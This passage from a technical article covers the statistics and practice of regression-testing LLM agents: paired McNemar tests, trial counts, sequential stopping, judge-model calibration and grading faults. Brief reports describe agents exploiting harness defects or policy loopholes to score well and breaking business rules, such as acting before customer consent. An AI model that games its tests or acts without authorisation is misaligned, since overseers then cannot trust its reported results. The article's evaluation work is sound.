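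A live model may also make a tool call that the recorded run never made. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of tool responses is then not enough, and the test needs a rule for unmatched calls. If the prompt has changed since the recording, the agent might no longer take the recorded steps.

Gonuguntla measured how quickly a recorded run stops being relevant after a model upgrade. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, worked on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. About 30% of the way through a run, the other model took over. Its next action differed from the recorded one in 74% of runs when the larger model took over and in 77% when the smaller one did. When the original model continued from the same point, the figures were 35% and 6%. After a switch, only 3% to 8% of the recorded actions were still valid on average. Both models were weak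 and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger models. Still, a recording of the old model is poor evidence of what its replacement will do.

### Which fixes can have a deterministic test

Whether a failure can become a fully repeatable test therefore depends on where the developer fixes it.

| Fix | Deterministic test? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard in a tool | Yes | Serve the model's request from the record and run the tool in a sandbox |
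| Routing code | Yes, for the choice of next step | Give the code the recorded output; simulate any step that the old run never reached |
| Prompt wording | No | Repeat live trials, from the failing step or from the start |
| Model upgrade | No | Run the suite live from the start |

Context handling is done in code, so a deterministic test could have covered the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. But if a model makes the routing decision, changing that decision means changing a prompt. For a prompt, a deterministic test can only establish that the intended text reaches the model.

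In *SelfHeal*, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) studied 930 agent bugs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums and found that only 5% to 7% of the fixes changed a prompt. Most changed code, parameters, library versions or outside resources. But people tend to post on such sites about missing libraries and calls that crash, and quality failures that raise no error probably need prompt changes more often, so the finding may be less encouraging for replay than it looks.

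Some failures need both kinds of test. One recorded request is enough to confirm that the tool blocks an unchecked refund, but the developer needs repeated live conversations to estimate how often the agent still completes a refund.

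## Can a small drop in quality be told from chance?

The online shop now has 200 test cases for its refund agent. A developer rewrites the system prompt and runs every case once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The agent passes 180 cases (90%) with the old prompt and 170 (85%) with the new one, but a second run with the old prompt might have scored lower too.

A tester can raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless change, or miss a regression by letting through a change that made the agent worse. A statistical test lets her limit both risks in advance. The significance level is the share of harmless changes that the test will flag, by convention 5%. Power is the share of real regressions of a given size that the test will catch, and testers usually aim for 80% or 90%. With a fixed amount of data, lowering one risk raises the other.

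The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a drop at least this large if the change made no difference. She flags the change if the p-value is below the significance level. The chance that the change is harmless also depends on how often such changes do harm, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that this chance is 3%.

### Only the flips count

Both versions ran on the same 200 cases, so the developer can compare their results case by case. The simplest calculation ignores this and treats the results as if they came from two separate sets of 200 cases. By this calculation, the p-value is about 0.065, so the drop is not significant.

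| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 164 | 16 |
| Old version fails | 6 | 14 |

McNemar published a test for tables like this in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapted it to language models. The 178 cases with the same verdict in both runs don't help to decide which version is better. The evidence is in the 22 flips. If the change made no difference, a flip is as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least 16 heads in 22 tosses:

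$$p = \frac{1}{2^{22}}\sum_{k=16}^{22}\binom{22}{k} = \frac{110{,}056}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.026$$

The paired test flags the change. It is one-sided, meaning it counts only results in which the new version looks worse. It is also exact, because it uses the actual coin-toss probabilities rather than an approximation.

The same five-point drop is stronger evidence of a real decline when fewer cases flip between passing and failing. With ten cases newly failing and none newly passing, the p-value is about 0.001. With 25 newly failing and 15 newly passing, it is about 0.077, and the test no longer flags the change.

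A significant result doesn't show how large the drop is. With 16 and 6 flips, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 percentage points. It also doesn't show how much the verdicts would differ in another run. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of coding agents, makes this point and repeats some of its runs for that reason.

### A drop of 0.3 points

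Kübler and colleagues at Amazon studied whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it worse. They first changed how they ran Llama-3.1 8B in four ways that should have had no effect, such as using another type of GPU or running it again. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the verdicts on 25,282 benchmark questions still flipped, in roughly equal numbers each way, and the test flagged none of the four changes. They then tried versions that store some of the model's numbers in fewer bits.

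| Model and change | Newly failing | Newly passing | Drop in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, other GPU type | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The second and third rows have almost the same number of flips, but only the third shows a decline. A gate that blocked any change with more than 5% flips would have stopped both.

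The claim that the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3% is based on the last row, which used 20,282 questions, but the evidence is weaker than "confidently" suggests. The questions came from several benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results in three ways. Pooling all the flips gave the p-value of 0.025, but combining separate p-values for each benchmark gave 0.076. The researchers flag a model if any of the three methods gives a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. To keep that rate at 5%, at least one method would have to give a p-value below about 0.017, and none did. The drop of 0.79 points would easily meet this stricter threshold.

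Only flips help detect a change in quality, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose verdict never changed. Without those questions, the test would still have caught 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model later caused. This suits small numerical changes to a model, but it is risky for an agent's regression suite. The shop most needs to keep its identity-check cases, and this approach would remove them because they pass every time until somebody edits the prompt.

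### How many trials a drop takes

The number of trials depends mainly on the size of the drop. To compare two pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ without pairing, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For 5% false alarms and 90% power, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 1.282. A fall from 90% to 80% then takes about 214 trials of each version. If the developer only wants to know whether the new version still meets a fixed threshold of 90%, she needs about 101 trials, because she doesn't have to measure the old version and allow for its variation.

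Pairing reduces the number when few cases flip. In the formula, the share of cases that flip replaces the expression in square brackets. The last column below assumes that 3% of cases newly pass, as in the 200-case example.

| Fall in pass rate | Against a fixed threshold | Two versions, unpaired (each) | Two versions, paired (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 101 | 214 | 137 |
| 90% to 85% | 362 | 745 | 377 |
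| 90% to 87% | 950 | 1,930 | 856 |
| 90% to 89% | 8,000 | 16,100 | 5,990 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly three to four times as many trials. A suite of 200 cases run once can't reliably detect a fall of three points, which is about the size of the one that Anthropic traced to a line in Claude Code's prompt. By the approximate power formula that Kübler and colleagues give, the suite would detect even a five-point fall only 69% of the time if 11% of cases flip, and 47% of the time if 20% do. A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that a change is harmless.

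Pairing works only when the trials cover different cases. If the developer runs a single case 200 times with each version, the seventh trial of one version has no special connection to the seventh trial of the other, so she needs the unpaired numbers.

### More cases or more trials of each case

She can collect more data by writing new cases or by repeating the ones she has. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two effects. If each version runs $n$ cases $K$ times each, the smallest difference that the comparison reliably detects is

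$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each version's results vary across repeated runs of the same case, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from case to case. Repeating trials reduces only the $\sigma^2$ terms, while adding cases reduces everything under the root. The first two rows below come from Miller's invented but plausible example, with 80% power and a two-sided test, and the third applies the same formula.

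| Cases | Trials of each case | Trials per version | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 198 | 13.2 points |
| 198 | 10 | 1,980 | 7.5 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | 4.2 points |

Even repeating the 198 cases endlessly would only lower the figure to 6.6 points. For the same number of trials, new cases are at least as good as repeats, but someone has to write them. Miller also gives the standard example for planning a suite, in which detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 cases even when repeated answers don't vary at all.

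Repeats help more when the two versions are very similar, because $\omega^2$ is then small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, variation between repeated answers usually exceeds variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

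The choice also depends on what the developer wants to know. Wang notes that variation between questions doesn't matter to someone who cares only about a specific set of questions. A suite of past failures can be such a set, and repeating those cases is enough to check whether the agent still handles them. But if she wants to know whether customers are getting worse service, she will learn a lot about five conversations from forty trials of five cases, and little about the rest.

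She must not count repeats as new cases. Suppose she runs all 200 cases five times with each version and every repeat gives the same verdict as before. The repeats show that the verdicts are stable but add no evidence about other cases. If she enters all 80 newly failing and 30 newly passing results into the coin-toss formula, the p-value still drops from 0.026 to about one in a million. Kübler and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the trials of each case. They then randomly swap the old and new averages within each case, thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled data show a drop at least as large as the real one.

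Near-copies cause a similar problem. Ten rewordings of one refund request tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than ten separate cases. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for rewordings by resampling each question with all its paraphrases.

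Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation that averaging over trials would remove into variation between cases, which remains.

### A third verdict

A gate that can only pass or fail a change must do one or the other even when there is too little data. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing framework for agents that adds a third verdict, inconclusive, and sends those results to a person. Suppose an agent must pass at least 85% of trials and passes 90% of those it runs. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 79% after 50 trials and 83% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 trials, the lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

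For regressions, AgentAssay compares the pass rates of the two versions. It reports a failure if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a margin the developer chooses. It reports a pass if the drop is not significant and there were enough trials to detect a drop of that size. Anything else is inconclusive. With a margin of ten points, the shop's result would be inconclusive, because AgentAssay's unpaired test requires 214 trials and the shop had 200.

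The rule can't reliably detect a drop equal to its margin. If the margin and the true drop are both ten points, the measured drop will be below ten about half the time, and the rule then can't report a failure however many trials there are. Most of those results will be inconclusive. This contradicts Bhardwaj's claim to have proved that, with enough trials, the framework will report a failure at least 90% of the time when the true drop equals the margin. A developer who wants to block ten-point drops reliably should set the margin lower, perhaps at five points.

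### Stopping early

AgentAssay can also stop a test once the evidence is clear, using the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for inspecting goods. Suppose the developer wants to tell a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%. She keeps a running score that starts at zero. A pass is more likely at 90%, so each pass lowers the score by $\ln(0.9/0.8)$, or 0.118. A failure is twice as likely at 80%, so each failure raises it by $\ln 2$, or 0.693. For 5% false alarms and 90% power, she accepts the version when the score falls to −2.25 and rejects it when the score reaches 2.89. Starting from zero, she would accept it after 20 straight passes or reject it after five straight failures.

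This takes about 54 trials on average by Wald's formulas, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with 101 for a test of fixed length. The average rises to about 80 trials if the true rate is 85%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 trials for the 80% case, but that doesn't follow from the paper's formulas.

Computing an ordinary p-value after every few trials and stopping when it falls below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate above 5%, because each look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes this problem and a remedy that works like betting. The developer starts with one euro. Before each flip, she bets half of her money, at even odds, that the case will be newly failing. If the change made no difference, the game is fair, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 euros is at most one in 20. She can therefore check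 after every flip and raise the alarm if she reaches 20 euros. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same principle to evaluate language models, keeping the false-alarm rate within its limit at every look.

This freedom somewhat reduces statistical power. After 16 newly failing cases and 6 newly passing ones, she would have $1.5^{16}\times0.5^{6}$, or about 10 euros. Unless she had reached 20 euros earlier in the run, she would not have raised the alarm, although the test at the end of the run flagged the change.

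*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that early stopping also requires running the cases in random order and keeping the model unchanged during the test. If a suite began with its easiest delivery questions, the test might accept the new version before running any refund questions.

### Comparing behaviour instead of verdicts

A pass/fail result discards most of the information in a trace, so AgentAssay also turns each trace into a behavioural fingerprint of 14 numbers. These cover how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it ran into errors and recovered, and what the run cost. AgentAssay then uses Hotelling's $T^2$, a multivariate test, to check whether the average fingerprints of two versions differ by more than chance would explain.

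Bhardwaj evaluated the framework in 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. One experiment compared testing methods.

| Method | New trials per check | Reported power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials, pass or fail | 100 | 0% |
| Early stopping, pass or fail | 22 | 0% |
| Early stopping with fingerprints | 20 | 86% |
| Full system, including stored traces | 0 | 94% |

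The pass-or-fail tests scored zero because every agent in this experiment passed every trial, so there was no drop in the pass rate to find. "Power" here means sensitivity to any change in behaviour. Hotelling's test doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, and would react to an agent that reached the same correct answer in fewer steps just as it would to one that took more. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. Without them, the 86% doesn't show how well fingerprints detect worse quality.

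The perfect pass rate also affects the 78% saving from early stopping. The test stopped after 22 trials every time because an unbroken run of passes always reaches the limit at the same point. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more trials.

According to Bhardwaj's own analysis, regression testing still requires running the new version of the agent, although the last row appears to suggest otherwise. Traces of the old version can't show what a new prompt or model will do. They can serve as the baseline, which halves the number of runs, but they are enough on their own only for other questions, such as which tools the tests have covered or whether the old version ever broke a rule.

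Fingerprints could still help a developer decide which traces to read. If the refund agent calls the identity tool less often after a change, its fingerprint may shift even when a careless grader passes every conversation. Before relying on fingerprint shifts as a warning, she should compare the old version with itself to see how often this produces false alarms, then restore a known fault to see whether the fingerprint detects it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method that included both checks.

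### Many slices, many chances of error

Testing 40 independent slices, each at the 5% level, produces at least one false alarm in 87% of runs, up from the 64% calculated earlier for 20 slices.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A slice is then flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the slices are related. AgentAssay uses Holm's version, which misses fewer regressions. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. If the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.00127 and 0.0020, Holm's method flags two slices and Bonferroni's flags one.

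Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a drop harder to detect in small slices. Without a correction, five newly failing cases and no newly passing ones are enough to flag a slice (p = 1/32). With Bonferroni's correction for 40 slices, it takes ten newly failing cases and no newly passing ones, and ten is half of a 20-case slice. In an unpaired comparison, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 463 trials per version in each slice with the correction, up from 214 without it.

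One way to lose less power is to test only the worst slice. Kübler and colleagues do this with whole benchmarks, picking the one with the largest drop relative to its expected variation and simulating how large the largest drop would be if nothing had changed. In their simulations, this method was best at detecting a decline in a single benchmark, while pooling all the flips was best when every benchmark got slightly worse. A team that doesn't know which kind of decline to expect can run both tests, splitting the 5% false-alarm rate equally between them.

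### Confirmation reruns

A team can also rerun the flagged slices before acting on an alarm. If a slice has to fail at the 5% level in two independent runs, its false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm among 40 slices drops from 87% to about 10%. Power also falls, because a real decline that each run would catch 90% of the time would be caught by both runs only 81% of the time.

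The rerun should include the old version. If the stored baseline was a lucky run, every new version will look worse than it, however often the new version runs. This can easily happen when a team keeps its best result as the number to beat. The team should also decide in advance how many reruns it will allow. If a change gets three attempts and needs to pass only one, a regression that each run catches 90% of the time gets through 27% of the time instead of 10%.

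### Slow decline

A gate can work as intended on every change and still let quality fall. Suppose each of ten releases makes the refund agent one percentage point worse, and the shop compares each release with the one before. Its gate blocks a change if the drop on the 200 cases is significant and at least five points. If the share of newly passing cases is the same as before, each release has about a 2% chance of being blocked. The chance that all ten get through is about four in five, and the pass rate then falls from 90% to 80%.

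Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. A slightly worse treatment that passes may become the standard for the next trial, and repeating this cycle can wear away the original benefit (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). Poorly run trials make biocreep more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%, because the two groups become more alike. Something similar would happen in an agent test if some trials of the new prompt received cached answers from the old one.

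*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the original evidence for the reference drug. The shop can do the same by comparing each release with both the previous version and a fixed older one. After ten one-point declines, a paired comparison with the original version on 200 cases would detect the ten-point fall about 97% of the time.

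A fixed baseline becomes harder to use when a provider withdraws the model behind it, because the team can no longer run the old version. If the team saved the old traces, it can score them again with the current grader, so that a change in grading doesn't look like a change in the agent. But the old traces are no longer a fair comparison once the cases or the data behind the tools have changed. The team should therefore run the old and new models side by side before the withdrawal date and record the difference in their scores, so that it can add any later declines to that difference.

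## Can a test's verdict be trusted?

Sample-size calculations normally assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that the refund agent's grader fails a share $r$ of the good conversations and passes a share $a$ of the bad ones. If the agent's true pass rate is $p$, the measured pass rate is

$$p(1-r)+(1-p)a$$

A true drop of $d$ points then appears as a drop of $d(1-a-r)$. With $r$ at 10% and $a$ at 20%, a fall from 90% to 85% looks like a fall from 83% to 79.5%. Detecting it in an unpaired comparison takes about 2,130 trials of each version instead of 745. More trials can make up for these errors if the grader makes them at the same rates for both versions. If the rates differ, more trials only make a wrong answer look more certain.

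### Code, judge models and people

The table draws on the comparison of graders in Anthropic's guide.

| Grader | What it can decide | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether a number, file, database entry or tool call meets an exact condition | Rejects valid answers in a form its author didn't expect |
| Judge model | Whether free text meets a written standard, such as explaining a refusal clearly | Gives different verdicts on the same text, or applies a standard that experts would not |
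| Person | Questions that need expert knowledge or taste | Works slowly, gets tired and disagrees with other people |

One test case can combine code, model and human checks. For the refund agent, code can check the amount in the database, a judge model can check whether the reply explained the refund, and a person can review a sample of the judge's verdicts. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge call for each quality being graded and telling the judge to answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

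### Calibrating a judge against people

To find out how far she can trust a judge model, the developer has an expert grade some saved conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the result for 100 conversations is this:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 86 | 4 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 6 |

The two agree on 92% of the conversations, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a conversation, then

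$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, and kappa is 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The top of the right-hand column matters most to the developer of a gate, because the judge missed four of the ten bad conversations. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting wrong passes and wrong failures separately for every line of the grading checklist, and checking whether verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded.

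Ten bad conversations are too few to measure the miss rate, which could plausibly be anything from 12% to 74%. Grading more random conversations would turn up failures slowly, so she can add failures from past incidents. The overall agreement then no longer describes normal traffic, but the estimate of the miss rate is more precise.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two answers in three benchmarks, for a total of about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where human experts had compared chatbot answers, each model's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement with the experts. A model that agreed with them 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Ties probably account for much of the gap, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa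 apparently includes them. The paper attributes the gap to a chance agreement of about one third, but that would give a kappa of 0.78.

A judge's rank also depended heavily on the questions. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A good result on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade refund conversations.

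Consistent verdicts are also weak evidence that a judge can be trusted. Qwen 3 8B gave the same verdict on about 99% of repeats, yet it favoured one position 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. If the developer shows a judge the old and new agents' replies side by side, and the old reply always comes first, a preference for the first position will look like a regression. Showing each pair in both orders would help her avoid this mistake. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and turned off the models' reasoning, so a judge that reasons before answering may do better.

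A consistent bias in a judge's scores matters less for comparisons than for fixed thresholds. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students checked 323 verdicts by GPT-5.4, which served as the judge, without seeing its scores. GPT-5.4 was stricter than the human reviewers by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, but it ranked the tested models in much the same order. A team could still use such a judge to learn which of two prompts was better, but a gate that required an average score of 4 would block versions that the reviewers would have let through.

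High agreement can also come from the wrong cause. If most unhelpful replies in the labelled set happen to be short, a judge that measures only length will look accurate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that a method that ignored the quality being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. The developer can test for this by editing a trace that passed. Removing the explanation from a reply should change the verdict on clarity, but changing the customer's name should not.

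Asking the same judge several times helps little when it keeps making the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that taking the majority of five votes raised one small judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing judges from different model families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

People are an imperfect standard too. On 200 technical answers in the same study, people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.56, slightly below the kappa of 0.62 between people and the best judge. When two experts disagree about a refund conversation, the developer may need to clarify the requirement before she can improve the judge.

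### When the judge changes

In August, the shop's judge passes 180 of 200 conversations, or 90%. By October, the developer has released a new prompt and moved to a newer judge model, and the pass rate is 84%. Either change could have caused the drop. She has kept August's traces, so she can check the judge's effect by having the new judge grade them, without running the agent again.

| | Old judge | New judge |
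|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, August traces | 90% | 85% |
| New prompt, October traces | not yet graded | 84% |

Five of the six points came from the change of judge. The remaining point is a difference of two cases, which could easily be chance. If the old judge is still available, she should also fill in the last cell by running it on the new prompt's replies, because the difference between the judges might depend on the prompt. For example, the new judge might be stricter only with short replies, and the new prompt might produce more of them.

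Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, warns that a newer judge can make an unchanged agent appear to improve or regress. It recommends recording the judge's model, prompt, grading criteria and output format as one version. Developers should keep that version fixed while comparing agents, and regrade old traces whenever they change any part of it.

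A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang gave judges of different sizes and releases the same fixed answers, and used McNemar's paired test to compare each judge with the next size or release. After correction for multiple comparisons, accuracy reliably improved in only two of the 18 steps, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. It did not reliably improve in any of the nine steps between releases of MiniMax's models. Two equally accurate judges can be wrong about different conversations, so changing the judge can change the verdicts of individual tests even if overall accuracy stays the same.

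Fixing the judge model's version by name may not be enough, because providers sometimes change a hosted model without renaming it. The developer can keep a small set of labelled traces and regrade them with the judge before each test run. The traces don't change, so a shift in their verdicts larger than the judge's usual variation must come from the judge or the software around it.

The software that reads a judge's verdict can also introduce errors. In one of Yang, Hou and Yang's experiments, two judges debated their verdicts, and the program chose the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's initial verdict. Accuracy rose by about 30 points during the debate for some pairs of judges, but the researchers had not logged how often this default applied, so they could not attribute the gain to the debate. A refund suite that counted unreadable verdicts as failures could report a regression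 because a new judge wrote "Passed" instead of "PASS".

Regrading works only if the traces contain the data the new grader needs. If a new check depends on the state of the database after the refund and nobody saved that state, the developer has to run the old agent again.

### When the test is wrong

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so no agent could reproduce their results exactly. With the test repaired and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed. The new harness changed the agent as well as the test, so bad grading may not explain the whole 53-point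 gain.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a grading fault in some of its own tasks. The tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

In another case, it is debatable whether the test was wrong. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that the test's author hadn't foreseen. Anthropic calls the result a better solution for the user, though a real airline might prefer to close the loophole. Somebody has to decide whether to change the policy or the expected result. Until then, the failed test does not show that the agent broke a rule.

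In Buleandra's example of a false improvement, a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test, and he was about to report the gain to Anthropic's researchers. When he read the transcripts, he saw that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses to cap the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test's harness. After he repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared, according to Arize.

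Comparing two versions on the same test doesn't cancel out a fault like this, because the older model ran into the defect more often. The same fault could hide a regression or create a false one. Reading traces is the surest way to find such faults, and the developer can begin with the flips, since they decide the comparison. In the earlier example, 22 of the 200 cases flipped, and she could read their old and new traces side by side in an afternoon. She should also read some conversations that passed both times, because a careless grader may have passed them wrongly.

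### Steps or results

Anthropic advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", so that tests don't reject valid routes. Yet its sample test for a refund agent requires calls to three tools, which verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. Arize recommends grading both the result and the path. An agent may reach the right result after running dangerous commands, or by retrying until it gets lucky.

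The best evidence on this question comes from *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their system extracts business rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions, adds others that a language model infers from general knowledge, and writes each as a situation, a request and a required response. It then sets up the situation in a database and has a simulated customer talk to the agent. In one example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it, charges Bob's card and reports success.

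The researchers tested τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom agents with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Human reviewers confirmed violations of 89 rules with the first and 121 with the second. Of the runs that contained a violation, 60% and 59% could not be identified as faulty from the final database state alone. In 42% and 37% of these faulty runs, the database had not changed. The others left it in a state that a correct run could also have produced, for instance because the agent acted before the customer said yes.

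These percentages come from conversations designed to tempt the agent into mistakes, so they may not match the failures of ordinary use. With a plain, cooperative customer, the DeepSeek agents broke only six of the rules. A test written for one situation can also check more from the final state. A developer who knows that Alice is making the request can require Bob's reservation to stay unchanged. But the developer can't tell from the database whether the customer agreed before or after the agent acted.

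A compromise is to check the result and require only the steps whose order matters. For the refund agent, the rule might require every refund call to follow a successful identity check for the same customer. The table compares this rule with other ways of grading a conversation in which the customer is owed a refund.

| What the agent did | Exact sequence of calls | Database only | All three tools called | Successful check before refund |
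|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked identity, refunded, confirmed | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Looked up the order, checked identity, refunded, confirmed | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Refunded, checked identity, confirmed | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Checked identity but the check failed, refunded, confirmed | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Only the last column gives the right verdict in all four rows. The developer still needs the database check, because an agent that never issues a refund can't break the ordering rule.

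AgenTest uses rules of this kind and is designed not to require unnecessary steps. For example, an agent would normally look up a reservation number before cancelling, but AgenTest drops that requirement if the customer can supply the number. In its conversations with cooperative customers, code could decide 492 of 579 checks (85%). A judge model handled the rest and had to quote the trace in support of each verdict. A program then searched the trace for the quotation and left the check undecided if it wasn't there.

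Human reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations (82.6%) that this combination reported for the DeepSeek agents. They confirmed only 7 of 28 failures reported by τ²-bench's own grader. That grader also fails agents for not finishing a task, which can happen without breaking a business rule, so the other 21 weren't necessarily grading errors.

The developer can decide which steps to require by asking whether anyone would object to a different order if the result were the same. Customers and auditors would object to a payment made before authorisation, or a deletion before consent. Nobody would mind if the agent read the returns policy before looking up the order. Quan and colleagues also recommend that, where possible, the tools themselves enforce rules about ownership and order.

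### Tests written by a model

A language model can write regression tests much faster than a person, but it may treat whatever the program currently does as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured this with 60,780 faults planted in the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The projects' own tests had missed about 16,400 faults that some test could detect and for which the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, generated a test. The model saw only the faulty code. Depending on the project, its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code for 8.4% to 16.9% of these faults. They did the reverse, revealing the fault, for only 2.4% to 4.8%. The remaining tests gave the same result on both versions.

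In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so that a normal call raised an error. The generated test passed only if that error occurred, so it would have failed as soon as somebody fixed the code. The researchers followed such tests through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% still enforced their fault at the end. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

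The imbalance arises partly because such tools normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, which rules out any test that would reveal a fault there. The study found tests that revealed faults only because the researchers also kept some that still failed after six rounds of revision. Having a better model write the tests would therefore not by itself remove the imbalance.

Tests generated from an agent's traces can also treat a bug as correct behaviour. Suppose a tool turns every conversation that ended without a complaint into a test that expects the same behaviour. A customer who got her refund without an identity check would have no reason to complain, so the tool might record the missing check as correct. The test would then fail when a developer fixed the agent.

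The percentages don't carry over to agents, since the study used artificial faults, ordinary code and one small model. The study also isn't evidence against tests that take only the situation from the trace and have a person write the requirement. Taking requirements from the prompt instead of behaviour reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Reviewers judged 12% of AgenTest's 551 rules incorrect, including 19 that contradicted the agent's instructions or tool documentation. A person should therefore compare each expected result with the shop's actual policy before adding the test to the suite.

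### Models that recognise a test

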